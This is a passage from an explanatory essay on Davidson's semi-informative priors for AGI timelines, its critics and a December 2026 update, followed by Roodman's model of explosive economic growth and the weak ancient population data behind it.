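His main defence was that readers don't have to think of AGI research as a series of attempts. The inputs produce a curve showing how likely AGI is to arrive in each year after 1956, and readers can judge that curve on its own. With inputs of 1/300 and one virtual success, the curve gives a 50% chance that AGI takes more than 300 years, a 20% chance that it takes more than 1,200, and a 3% chance that it takes more than 10,000. Those odds seem reasonable for somebody who has very little idea when AGI will arrive.

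Other curves that start with the same annual chance give fairly similar forecasts. If the chance stayed at 1/300 despite repeated failures, the forecast would be 5.2% instead of 4.2%. With a starting chance of 1/100, the gap is wider, at 15% against 8.9%. Davidson expected any reasonable alternative to stay within a factor of two of his result, though he admitted that his argument for this was not conclusive.

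Only a curve that singles out the years from 2021 to 2036 as unusually likely or unlikely would break this limit. He was right that a person in isolation has no grounds for drawing such a curve, but other people may have them. Cotra's forecast rests on the claim that affordable computation will pass through the important range in these decades. If she is right, the isolated person's curve has the wrong shape, and the limit of a factor of two does not hold.

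### Could anyone have succeeded in 1957?

A related complaint is that the framework gives the first year of research the highest chance of success, even though nobody could have built AGI in 1957 with the computers and ideas of the time. A simple fix is to start the count later, when success had become at least conceivable. But the chance would not have jumped from zero to its full value in a single year, so Davidson also built what he called a conjunctive model.

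In this model, AGI requires several separate achievements, such as human-level vision and human-level planning, and each has its own semi-informative prior. Suppose there are two, and suppose again that the chance of finishing both within 100 years is 25%. Each must then have a 50% chance, which means a first-trial probability of 1/100. The chance of achieving both in the first year is 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 10,000, compared with one in 300 before. The chance of having both by the end of 2020 is (64/163)², or 15.4%, and by the end of 2036 it is (80/179)², or 20.0%. Given that at least one was still missing in 2020, the chance of completing the set by 2036 is

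(20.0 − 15.4)/(100 − 15.4) = 5.4%

A more realistic model of the early years raises the forecast slightly, from 4.2% to 5.4%. With 100 separate achievements, the forecast is 6.9%. The total probability for the century is fixed, so lowering it for the 1950s and 1960s raises it for later decades. Davidson found a similar but stronger effect when the steps had to come in order.

This result depends on not knowing how much is left to do. The person in isolation can't tell whether one achievement was missing in 2020 or fifty. If somebody did know, the answer could be very different. Davidson worked out an example using Laplace's generous starting point for each unsolved problem:

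| Independent problems still unsolved in 2020 | All solved by 2036 | All solved by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 61% |
| 2 | 4% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 8% |

Three remaining problems are enough to bring the forecast below 1%, even if each has a one in five chance of being solved. This is a much better argument for scepticism than the length of the failure. Its weak point is the assumption that the problems are independent. Under that assumption, even solving 997 problems out of 1,000 would give researchers no reason for hope about the last three. In practice a method that solves one problem often solves others, a possibility that had also influenced Karnofsky's estimate in 2016. Davidson left this question out of his estimate because settling it requires knowledge of how AI works.

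### The choice of comparisons

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the report, points out that the choice of reference classes makes a very big difference to the conclusions. (The guide gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%, but this is a slip. 4% is roughly the forecast for 2036, and a first-trial probability that high would raise the forecast to about 15%.)

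The reviewers proposed several other classes, including ancient ambitions that seemed crazily hard, such as immortality, teleportation, flying to the moon and turning lead into gold cheaply. Another was the time between a technology's first conception and its realisation, as with flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. Davidson listed these in a footnote and said he wasn't sure what first-trial probabilities they would suggest. Some of these classes look less favourable to AGI than the ones he used. He had tried to include classes that could push the estimate either way, but he had also picked ones he could get a number from.

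Hindsight may also have affected the first-trial probability, which is supposed to describe a belief from 1956. Davidson chose it in 2020, knowing that the early optimists had been wrong. A reader suggested that people at Dartmouth might have thought very high odds reasonable. Davidson replied that their optimism was some reason to go higher, though not as high as 50%, and accepted that knowing of the failure might have influenced his range. If so, he counted the failure twice, and his forecast was too low.

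One reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's guide, *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, is much harsher. The reader calls the prior useless and denies that there is a clear-cut first attempt, let alone one with a sensible probability that bears on all the later ones. The objection about the first attempt is less damaging than it sounds, since nobody has to judge the first year directly. Davidson mostly reasoned about what might happen in 50 or 100 years and worked backwards. But he still had to estimate the chance that a field like AI succeeds within a century, and people who find that question meaningless will get nothing from the rest of his method.

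### Would the same method predict miracles?

The method gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 despite 64 years of failure. A critic might ask what probability it would give to the coming of the Messiah or the discovery of the philosopher's stone, which also haven't happened.

Davidson replied that such cases call for different inputs. AGI gets a first-trial probability of 1/300 largely because a serious scientific field is trying to build it, and no such field is looking for the philosopher's stone. Alchemists also started many centuries ago, so there are more failures to count. The philosopher's stone should get a far higher chance of being impossible than AGI, because human beings prove that general intelligence can exist. For some projects, such as a large colony on Mars, there would be plain warning signs long in advance, and their absence is enough to rule out success next year without a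 prior.

These replies deal with the absurd cases only because the user already knows they are absurd and chooses inputs to match. Technologies that serious people pursue are harder cases, and a reader named a few to Davidson, including mind reading and medicine that extends life faster than people age. Davidson agreed that his method could apply to other technologies. He meant his ceiling of 1/100 to check whether the method would give sensible answers for all of them together, and he admitted that he had no good argument for going lower.

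History could provide a better check. Davidson suggested that future researchers list the things that people in 1920 expected to be important in the 20th century, and test how well his method would have predicted which of them arrived.

### What should anyone do with a single number?

The report appeared with three outside reviews and Davidson's replies to them. The economist Robin Hanson opened his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by complaining about the report's presentation. He wrote that an ideal mathematical paper makes its assumptions clear in the introduction, so that readers who trust the author can update their beliefs without reading further, whereas in less ideal papers readers have to search the whole text for the key assumptions. The published version lists its four inputs at the start, but much of the reasoning behind 1/300, the number that matters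 most, is in separate supplementary documents.

Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who works on reasoning under uncertainty, called the report the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI would arrive, but said he wouldn't bet money on its conclusions. He suspected that ten clever people could think of many factors Davidson had missed, such as a government hostile to AI research or a war over a breakthrough. He also thought Davidson gave too little attention to how the chances would change after each advance.

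Halpern's main objection was to expressing this much uncertainty as a single probability. A 50% chance of heads can mean that someone knows the coin is fair or that they know nothing about it. He wanted to use a set of probability distributions, each with its own weight, and a decision rule that takes the lack of confidence into account. He favoured choosing the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best one available.

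Davidson answered with an example about whether to invest in AI safety. Investing is worth 3 if AGI is near and nothing if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 in either case. Five forecasts seem equally credible, and only one of them puts AGI near. On average, investing is worth 3/5, which is less than 1, so someone who maximises expected value would not invest. But a person who invests can regret it by at most 1, while a person who doesn't can regret it by 2, so by Halpern's rule they should invest.

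One critic later read all three reviews as strongly negative, meaning that anyone who agreed with them would not base decisions on the report's reasoning. Davidson thought this was unfair to Halpern and to Hájek and Strasser. He believed they had objected to the precision of his numbers and his use of a single probability measure, but had not said the estimate was too high or too low. That is a fair description of Halpern's review, but it offers limited reassurance to a funder who wanted to know whether 10% by 2036 was about right. Halpern thought Davidson's figure was probably as reasonable as any other single estimate, but he did not think a single estimate was the right thing to look for.

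## What changes when effort and computing power are counted instead of years?

The 4% estimate treats every year since 1956 as an equal attempt to build AGI. But the field grew from perhaps ten people in 1956 to about 22,400 publishing researchers in 2019. Davidson repeated the calculation with two other measures of effort, the work AI researchers had done and the computation used in the largest training run. The person in isolation still doesn't know what AI systems can do, but now learns these two numbers once a year.

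Counting researchers' work raises the central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%, and counting computation raises it to 15%. Both were growing unusually fast in 2020, so more attempts fit into the following 16 years.

### Counting researchers

A researcher-year is one person's work for one year. In this version, each 1% increase in a field's total researcher-years counts as one attempt. After 100,000 researcher-years, a field needs another 1,000 to make its next attempt, and after 200,000 it needs 2,000.

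Davidson used percentages because he was unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort required. If every researcher-year were an equal attempt and the field kept growing exponentially, most of the probability of AGI would fall within a period of about 20 years. That range is far too narrow for someone who doesn't know whether AGI takes a hundred thousand researcher-years or a hundred million. Treating researcher-years as equal attempts would also mean that after 1,000 years of failure by an ever-growing field, the chance of success in the next year would be as high as before.

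He also derived the percentage rule from a standard economic model of research:

*dA/dt = δLA<sup>φ</sup>*

Here *A* is the level of AI technology, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier and negative if the easy ideas run out. During the 20th century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a fairly steady rate, which suggests that φ is less than 1. In that case, *A* is proportional to the total number of researcher-years raised to the power 1/(1 − φ). Each 1% rise in researcher-years then improves the technology by a fixed percentage, which is about 2% if φ is 0.5.

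For the last step, Davidson assumed that each 1% improvement in the technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. One could instead assume that later improvements are more likely to produce it, since 1% of an advanced technology is a bigger absolute step. He preferred his assumption because impressive breakthroughs don't seem to become more frequent with each further 1%.

### From years to researcher-years

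The first-trial probability of 1/300 is a chance per year, so he had to convert it. He assumed that 1/300 suits a field that grows at a typical rate. For that rate he used 4.3% a year, the growth rate of the effective number of researchers in the United States between 1930 and 2014. If AI research had grown at that rate, the forecast would stay at 4.2%.

AI research seemed to be growing much faster. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers rose from 10,319 to 88,429 in 20 years, or 11.4% a year, and Davidson used 11% for researchers. At 11%, the total effort grows as much in one year as a typical field's does in about two and a half. The 64 years of failure therefore count as 160, and the 16 years to 2036 count as 40. With one virtual success, the chance of AGI by 2036 is

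40/(299 + 160 + 40) = 8.0%

There are two and a half times as many attempts, but the probability doesn't quite double, because the extra attempts before 2021 all failed. As long as growth is steady, no growth rate can take the forecast above 20%, the same limit as for calendar years.

Both growth rates are uncertain. Paper counts are only a proxy for the number of researchers, and estimates from the other sources Davidson found for the growth of AI research range from 3% to 21% a year. The 4.3% is an average weighted towards large fields, and small fields may normally grow faster. If 8.6% is typical for a field like AI, the forecast is 5.1%, so most of the increase from 4% to 8% depends on comparing AI with the 4.3% average. Davidson's range for this method was 2% to 15%.

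### Counting computation

When computation is the measure, each 1% rise in the record amount used to train a single AI system counts as one attempt. Davidson would have preferred to count all the computation used in AI research, but that is harder to measure and forecast.

To convert the first-trial probability again, he needed to know how much research a doubling of computation is equivalent to. He took a rough answer from the OpenAI study of image recognition that Cotra had used for algorithms. In that study, the computation needed fell by a factor of 44 over seven years, or about five and a half halvings. At 11% growth, the total number of researcher-years roughly doubles in that time. One doubling of research seemed to do as much as about five doublings of computation, so he used five. A typical field takes about 16 years to double its total effort, so each doubling of computation counts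 as a little over three typical years.

The forecast also depends on how large training runs will be in 2036. Davidson started from GPT-3, which used about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and cost around $4.6 million. He assumed, based on Cotra's draft, that computation would become 100 times cheaper by 2036. The forecast was 7% in a conservative case where the largest run costs $100 million and 13% in an aggressive case where it costs $100 billion, or about 10% on average.

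The two forecasts depend heavily on how many doublings of computation one doubling of research is worth. They rise to 13% and 22% if it is worth only one, and fall to 4.4% and 8.1% if it is worth ten.

### Adding numbers from biology

The increase from 10% to 15% comes from biology. Davidson started from the amounts of computation in a human lifetime (10<sup>24</sup> FLOP) and in evolution (10<sup>41</sup>), which Cotra also used. He added 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, which a brain running at Carlsmith's 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s performs in two weeks. He used these numbers in three ways:

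- **Lifetime:** There is a 50% chance of AGI by the time the largest training run reaches 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, counting attempts from 1956.
- **Evolution:** There is a 50% chance by 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, and no chance below 10<sup>21</sup>. The lower limit assumes that the first AGI will need at least as much computing power as a brain and that its developers will have to run it for two weeks to find the bugs.
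- **Even spread:** Each factor of ten between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>41</sup> is equally likely to be the one that produces AGI, with a 20% chance that AGI takes more than 10<sup>41</sup>.

The evolution version starts counting at 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, and the chance of success reaches 50% after computing power has grown by 20 factors of ten. GPT-3 had used 2.5 of these without producing AGI, and the conservative case adds 3.3 more by 2036. The usual formula then gives 3.3/(20 + 2.5 + 3.3), or 13%. This is higher than most of the other forecasts because the late start excludes earlier failures, which leaves little evidence to lower the estimate.

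A 50% chance by 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP may look low, given that evolution produced intelligence with that much computation. Davidson chose it partly because his framework's distributions always leave a good deal of probability for very late success. If a user insists on 90% by some distant point, the framework can fit that only by putting most of the probability near the start. The even spread avoids this problem because it isn't one of the framework's own distributions.

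| Method | Largest run costs $100 million in 2036 | Largest run costs $100 billion in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Converted from research | 7% | 13% |
| Lifetime | 9% | 16% |
| Evolution | 13% | 22% |
| Even spread | 15% | 28% |
| Average | 11% | 20% |

He weighted the four methods equally and the two spending cases equally to get his central estimate of 15%. His range was 2% to 25%.

### Is this still an outside view?

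Davidson wrote that using the biological quantities departs somewhat from the spirit of his report, but he kept them because the results were broadly similar to those from his other methods, which seemed to make the findings more robust.

The departure is larger than that suggests, because his own list of evidence that the prior should ignore includes estimates of the computation required to develop AGI and comparisons between AI systems and the brain. Three of the four methods in the table use such evidence. The fourth uses a measurement of progress in image recognition, which he admitted is not strictly allowed either, though he used it only as a rough guide to the exchange rate. All four methods share assumptions about spending and prices, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

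The calendar-year and researcher-year forecasts are ordinary outside views, which compare AI with other research fields and adjust for how fast it has grown. The computation forecasts are better described as a simplified version of Cotra's inside view, with a much more cautious assumption about what happens when developers reach each amount of computation. They are still adjusted for past failures as an outside view would be, but a person in isolation would have no reason to start the count at 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP.

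### Combining the forecasts

For his overall estimate, Davidson gave 30% of the initial weight to calendar years, 30% to researcher-years, 30% to computation and 10% to the possibility that AGI will never arrive. He then adjusted the weights for the failure to build AGI by the end of 2020. A method that made AGI by 2020 fairly likely loses weight to one that made it unlikely. (He calls the set of weights a hyperprior, since it is a prior over several priors.)

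He at first thought this adjustment was optional, but changed his mind because fixed weights lead to contradictions. He illustrated this with a button that either makes a popping sound on half of all presses or never makes one, with the two possibilities equally likely. Someone who keeps the weights equal after every silent press will always give the next press a 25% chance of a pop. This implies a 58% chance of at least one pop in three presses, even though the button has only a 50% chance of working. Avoiding this contradiction requires treating each silent press as evidence that the button doesn't work.

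The table below applies the same reasoning to the central case, in which the largest training run in 2036 costs $1 billion. The initial weights are Davidson's, and the other columns are approximations calculated from his formula and inputs.

| Method | Initial weight | Chance it gave to no AGI by 2020 | Weight after 2020 | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30% | 82% | 33% | 4% |
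| Researcher-years | 30% | 65% | 26% | 8% |
| Computation, converted from research | 5% | 61% | 4% | 9% |
| Computation, lifetime | 10% | 51% | 7% | 11% |
| Computation, evolution | 15% | 89% | 18% | 16% |
| AGI is impossible | 10% | 100% | 13% | 0% |

The weighted average is a little over 7%. Davidson's own calculation gave 7.5%, which he reported as about 8%.

The adjustment changes the weights only modestly, because none of these methods made AGI by 2020 more likely than not. It matters more for people who start with extreme views. In one of his examples, someone gives equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. The forecast is 9.5% with fixed weights and 5.4% after the adjustment, because the weight on 1/10 drops from a third to about 7%.

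The evolution method gains weight despite having the highest forecast, because its late start excludes most of the failures. It has 15% of the initial weight but supplies nearly 3 of the 7 percentage points. Together with the lifetime method, it accounts for about half of the final estimate. Without these two biological methods, the central forecast would be roughly 5%, only slightly above the original 4%. Much of the apparent gain from counting effort in several ways therefore comes from evidence that the prior was meant to leave out.

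Davidson also used the 10% he assigned to impossibility to represent the view that AGI requires so many separate breakthroughs that even a century of research would have almost no chance of finding them all.

### How wide is the range?

Davidson gave a low estimate and a high one along with the central 8%:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (per year) | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
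| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on impossibility | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

He set all the weights by intuition. He considered the low and high estimates quite extreme, because the low one combines several cautious choices and the high one several bold ones. The high estimate also starts most of its counts late, at 2000 or at 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. A late start matters more here than it did for calendar years, because it discards more failures. If researcher-years count only from 2000, the central forecast for that method rises from 8% to 10% and the high one from 15% to 25%. Using half a virtual success instead of one lowers the 8% to 6%, and he treated the two changes as roughly cancelling out.

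The forecast for 2100 is much lower than Cotra's 78%, partly because Davidson assumed slower growth after 2036. The number of researchers would increase by only 4.3% a year and spending on the largest run would stop rising, though computation would keep getting cheaper. The rest of the difference comes from the shape of the curve, since AGI looks harder the longer people fail to build it. Epoch AI summarised the result as a probability that reaches 10% around 2044 but doesn't reach 50% until some time after 2100.

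### The forecast in December 2026

Six more years have passed. If nobody builds AGI before the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failed years since 1956, with ten left until the end of 2036. The calendar-year forecast is then

10/(299 + 70 + 10) = 10/379 = 2.6%

The denominator is the same as in the 2020 forecast, because years have only moved from the future to the past, so the probability shrinks in proportion to the time left. The researcher-year forecast shrinks in the same way, from 8% to 5%, if the field has kept growing at 11%. When Davidson counted the years to 2025 as failures in advance, his overall estimate fell from 8.0% to 4.6%.

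Some people would say that AGI already exists. According to Latent Space, an AI engineering newsletter, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said that AGI had arrived when the company launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

Computation needs a separate calculation because it has not grown at the pace he assumed. Training GPT-3 used 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and cost $4.6 million. A $1 billion run, with computation 100 times cheaper, would use about 6.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Counting each 1% increase from GPT-3 to that level as an attempt, the central case allowed for about 1,000 attempts between 2020 and 2036.

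About three quarters of these attempts had happened by July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. According to its overview of its findings, the largest known training run is that of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at roughly 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. That is about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3, which counts as some 740 attempts in five years. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest run kept growing at that rate, it would pass 6.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in early 2027, nearly a decade ahead of schedule.

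Spending explains much of the difference. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the cost of training large models grows 2.4-fold a year, and the most advanced ones already cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Spending passed the conservative case of $100 million by 2036 more than ten years early, and $1 billion now looks far too low as well.

The effect on the forecast depends on how large training runs become over the next ten years. If the largest run in 2036 is still 6.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, most of the attempts are already over, and the evolution method's forecast drops from 16% to about 4%. Using this figure in the central mix, with the weights adjusted again for the failures since 2020, gives a roughly 3% chance of AGI by 2036. If spending instead reaches the $100 billion of the aggressive case, the largest run would use 6.5 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. That would leave about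 720 attempts, nearly as many as there were between GPT-3 and Grok 4, and the overall forecast would be a little under 5%.

So the prior that gave 8% in 2021 gives something like 3% to 5% in December 2026.

### Why faster growth lowers the forecast

Oddly, a boom in AI makes AGI look less likely in this framework. If the level of computation for 2036 is held fixed, any increase that arrives early counts only as an attempt that has already failed.

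Davidson recognised a version of this problem, listing as a drawback that his models don't treat growth in research as evidence that earlier research went well. He also wrote that $100 billion training runs were plausible only if smaller ones had shown promising and profitable results. By that reasoning, some of the 740 attempts since GPT-3 are signs of success as well as failures, because companies would be unlikely to have kept multiplying their spending if larger models had been no better.

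Record-breaking training runs have also become a poor measure of effort. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, so GPT-5 does not count as an attempt under this definition. Yet GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, while Grok 4, which used a record amount of computation, scored 147. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a fifth of Grok 4's total. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) described this figure as bad news for any treaty that relies on monitoring large computers.

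Davidson would have preferred to measure all the computation used in AI research, and that measure fits these years better. Epoch AI thought it likely that GPT-5 took more computation than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. It estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024 and about $9 billion in 2025.

Counting researcher-years raises a similar difficulty. Davidson noted that the number of AI researchers must eventually level off unless AI systems add to the effective number. OpenAI says its systems have begun to do so. Latent Space reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, called GPT-6 Astra the automated research intern he had wanted. There is no settled way to convert such work into researcher-years. If it counts for much, attempts are now happening considerably faster than 11% growth implies, and this method's 5%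 estimate is too low.

### The evidence that the prior leaves out

Davidson meant to leave out what AI systems can do, how they work and how fast they are improving, along with the opinions of AI researchers. He wanted a starting point that people could agree on before they argued about the rest.

He said that such a starting point is sometimes useless. In his example, once Apple has announced the next iPhone's release date, there is no point in working out a prior from the history of earlier phones. He thought a prior was still useful for AI in 2021, because the evidence about its progress was hard to interpret.

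He named running a company, writing a novel, being a good parent and conducting scientific research as things AI systems were then nowhere near doing as well as people. AI's ability to do scientific research has since changed a great deal. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits the model with helping to solve long-standing problems in mathematics. The model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematical problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. Both scores are too close to the maximum for the tests to measure much further improvement.

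The pace has not slackened since. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, set a record of 174 on the Capabilities Index, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported. That was above the trend for reasoning models before Astra. (Epoch AI revised the index that month, so the gap between 174 and Grok 4's earlier 147 is only a rough guide.)

Ordinary work has turned out to be harder for AI models than the benchmarks. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, according to its *Our latest work*. The six included Fable 5.2 and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch AI's index. GPT-6 Astra also scored only 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of completing tasks on a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task, according to OpenAI.

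The test of real work deserves more weight than the benchmarks in judging whether AGI already exists. Davidson's definition covers virtually every cognitive task, and a research organisation's daily work is much closer to that than a set of problems with known answers. The test covers only one employer's tasks, but a system that met the definition should have passed it. Whether AGI will exist by 2036 depends as much on the speed of improvement as on the remaining gap. The saturated tests and the record on the index are strong evidence for an earlier date, and the person in isolation has seen none of this evidence.

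The prior still affects how strong the evidence has to be. A forecast of 4% means odds of 1 to 24, so raising it to 50% would take evidence that is 24 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it takes longer. Starting from the low estimate of 1%, the evidence would have to be 99 times as likely. Estimating that ratio requires a view about how today's systems work and what they still lack.

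## Does the history of economic growth point to an explosion?

Davidson's first report drew on about six decades of AI research. Roodman had already used a much longer record, the output of the world economy since 10,000 BC, to examine whether a dramatic acceleration in growth this century is plausible.

The evidence is mixed. In the United States, income per person has grown by a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820, doubling about every 41 years. If other rich countries do much the same while poor ones catch up and population levels off, world output should eventually grow by 2.5% a year or less. Over thousands of years, though, growth has become far faster. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical paper behind his report, Roodman (2020) notes that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings perhaps took millennia.

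### Growth with a shrinking doubling time

An economy that grows 3% a year doubles every 23 years, however large it gets. This is exponential growth, which eventually makes the economy huge but never infinite.

Now suppose that the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the economy is then twice as big and grows twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 500 years. The one after that takes 250, then 125, and so on. These times never add up to more than 2,000 years, however many doublings there are. After 20 doublings, the economy is about a million times its original size, and the infinitely many doublings that remain all happen in less than a day.

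Roodman's equation covers both cases:

*growth rate = s × Y<sup>B</sup>*

Here *Y* is output and *s* is a constant. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential, and if *B* is 1, it follows the example above. If *B* is above 0, output reaches infinity at a finite date. With Roodman's estimate of 0.55, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before, and output reaches infinity after about 3,150 years instead of 2,000.

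In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Roodman suspects the choice of date was a joke. The curve had been wrong for decades by that day, since population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by about half.

### More people, more ideas

The standard explanation for the acceleration comes from *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993). One of its two assumptions is that more people have more ideas, and that everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. For example, any number of farmers can copy a better plough. If each person is equally likely to come up with an improvement, twice as many people will improve technology twice as fast.

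The other assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. For most of history, better technology did not make people richer for long, because population grew until incomes fell back to subsistence. Together the assumptions form a loop, in which more people have more ideas, ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. The population's growth rate should then be proportional to its size, and Kremer found that over most of history it was. He also found that among societies isolated from one another, those that started with more people had faster growth in technology and population.

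Roodman illustrates a modern version of the loop with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills would by itself double output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four units. With four times as much to invest, the next generation adds four units to each input instead of one, taking each from two to six. Output then grows ninefold (3 × 3), to 36 units, compared with fourfold in the first generation.

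The growth models that economists usually teach don't produce this result. Growth settles down in Robert Solow's model of the 1950s because he assumed that technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates that don't depend on output. Roodman concludes that accelerating growth is easier to explain than steady growth.

The loop has weakened because people no longer have more children as they get richer. More output still funds more research, but it no longer increases the number of people who can do it. Women had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. One explanation is that advanced technology makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and invest more in each.

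In Roodman's formulas, how easily growth becomes explosive depends heavily on whether population responds to output. Like the research model that Davidson used, the formulas have an exponent that is negative if ideas get harder to find. If population responds to output, Roodman's example economy is explosive for any value above −9. He estimated the actual value at about −3 from American data, so ideas could get much harder to find without preventing an explosion. But if population grows at a rate that doesn't depend on output, an explosion requires a value above about −1.6, and −3 leads to steady growth. Whether growth can accelerate again as it did in the past therefore depends on finding a substitute for the extra people that higher output used to bring. Davidson's second report argues that AI could be that substitute.

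### Roodman's forecast

Roodman's data run from 10,000 BC, when 4 million people lived on $400 a year each and world output was $1.6 billion, to 2019, when output was $73.6 trillion (all in 1990 dollars). He fitted an equation in which the growth rate combines the term *s* × *Y<sup>B</sup>*, a constant rate of decay, and random shocks. The shocks represent events such as plagues and lucky inventions, and their effects last because output at each moment influences later growth.

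The fitted equation can generate alternative histories from the same starting point. In a sample of 20, one economy explodes by 3000 BC, while others still have not by AD 5000. Starting from output in 2019, the chance that the economy never explodes is about 1 in 10<sup>69</sup>, although Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make an explosion possible but not inevitable. The median explosion date is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Davidson reports in *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth* that the model gives a 50% chance of 30% annual growth by 2043.

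That range covers only the uncertainty in estimating the median. It does not allow for the possibility that the equation is wrong. The date also changes with the data:

| Data | Median date of explosion |
|---|---|
| World output since 10,000 BC (Roodman's preference) | 2047 |
| The same, with all the early figures lowered | 2050 |
| The same, with all the early figures raised | 2043 |
| World output since 1 million BC, ten-yearly figures after 1950 | 2041 |
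| World output since 1 million BC, annual figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| World population since 10,000 BC | 2175 |

The forecasts based on output are fairly close together, but the one based on population is more than a century later because population growth has slowed so much. The model fits output per person so badly that the typical simulated history explodes by 6600 BC. When Roodman started from 1 million BC and used annual figures after 1950, the model implied a 98% chance that growth would never take off.

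Roodman also checked how surprising each period would have been to someone who had fitted the model only to earlier data. Output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were above the 90th percentile. Since 1990, the figures have all been low relative to the simulations. If the model were right, the surprises would be scattered at random, so these runs of high and low values are strong evidence against it.

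The model's recent error is large. A smooth curve with Roodman's value of *B* that reaches infinity in 2047 would have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019, but actual growth had averaged 3.7% since 2000. The model predicts growth from the level of output alone, so this gap doesn't affect its forecast, which has the economy speeding up at once. If the forecast instead starts from the actual doubling time of 19 years and shortens each later doubling by the same proportion, the explosion moves to about 2060. This later date still assumes that doubling times have started to shrink again.

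### How Roodman read an infinite forecast

Roodman did not believe output would become infinite, and took the result as a sign that the model was being used outside the conditions in which it works. He suggested that it left out three things: inventions take time to spread, people change their behaviour when circumstances change, and the economy can use up the energy and natural resources it depends on. When he added such resources to a simulation, output shot up and then collapsed to almost nothing.

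He concluded that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. If the long-run pattern continued, he expected another explosion, which would be finite but possibly very large, and he considered AI the most plausible cause. He also thought a collapse was possible. He offered the model as a challenge to the conventional forecast, and believed that giving it even a little weight should make extreme outcomes seem more likely.

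This claim is much weaker than a median date of 2047, and easier to defend. But it doesn't settle how much weight the model should get, which depends partly on how much anyone knows about the ancient economy.

### Are the ancient figures guesses?

Most of the early population figures come from the *Atlas of World Population History* (McEvedy and Jones, 1978). In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, the economist Guinnane (2021) calls most of the atlas's pre-1500 figures little more than guesses. For Burma, McEvedy and Jones cite a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onwards, yet they give populations back to 400 BC. For 35% of countries, they assume the same growth between AD 1 and AD 1000.

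McEvedy and Jones also chose some numbers to fit the pattern they expected. They defended their world total for AD 1 partly on the grounds that it fit an exponentially rising curve. Guinnane points out that other estimates of world population agree with theirs largely by construction, so the agreement offers little reassurance.

The output figures have the same weakness, because they are population multiplied by an estimate of income per person. Roodman had income estimates for AD 1, 1000 and 1500, and assumed a subsistence income for 10,000 BC. For the dates in between, he assumed income rose and fell with population. As a result, income per person falls in his data between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black Death made surviving Europeans richer.

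Even taken at face value, the population figures don't show a steady acceleration. These are some of Kremer's estimates, as given by Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, and by Equitable Growth for the later dates:

| Start | End | Years to roughly double |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million (4000 BC) | 14 million (3000 BC) | 1,000 |
| 50 million (1000 BC) | 100 million (500 BC) | 500 |
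| 100 million (500 BC) | 200 million (AD 600) | 1,100 |
| 200 million (AD 600) | 425 million (1500) | 900 |
| 1.2 billion (1850) | 2.5 billion (1950) | 100 |

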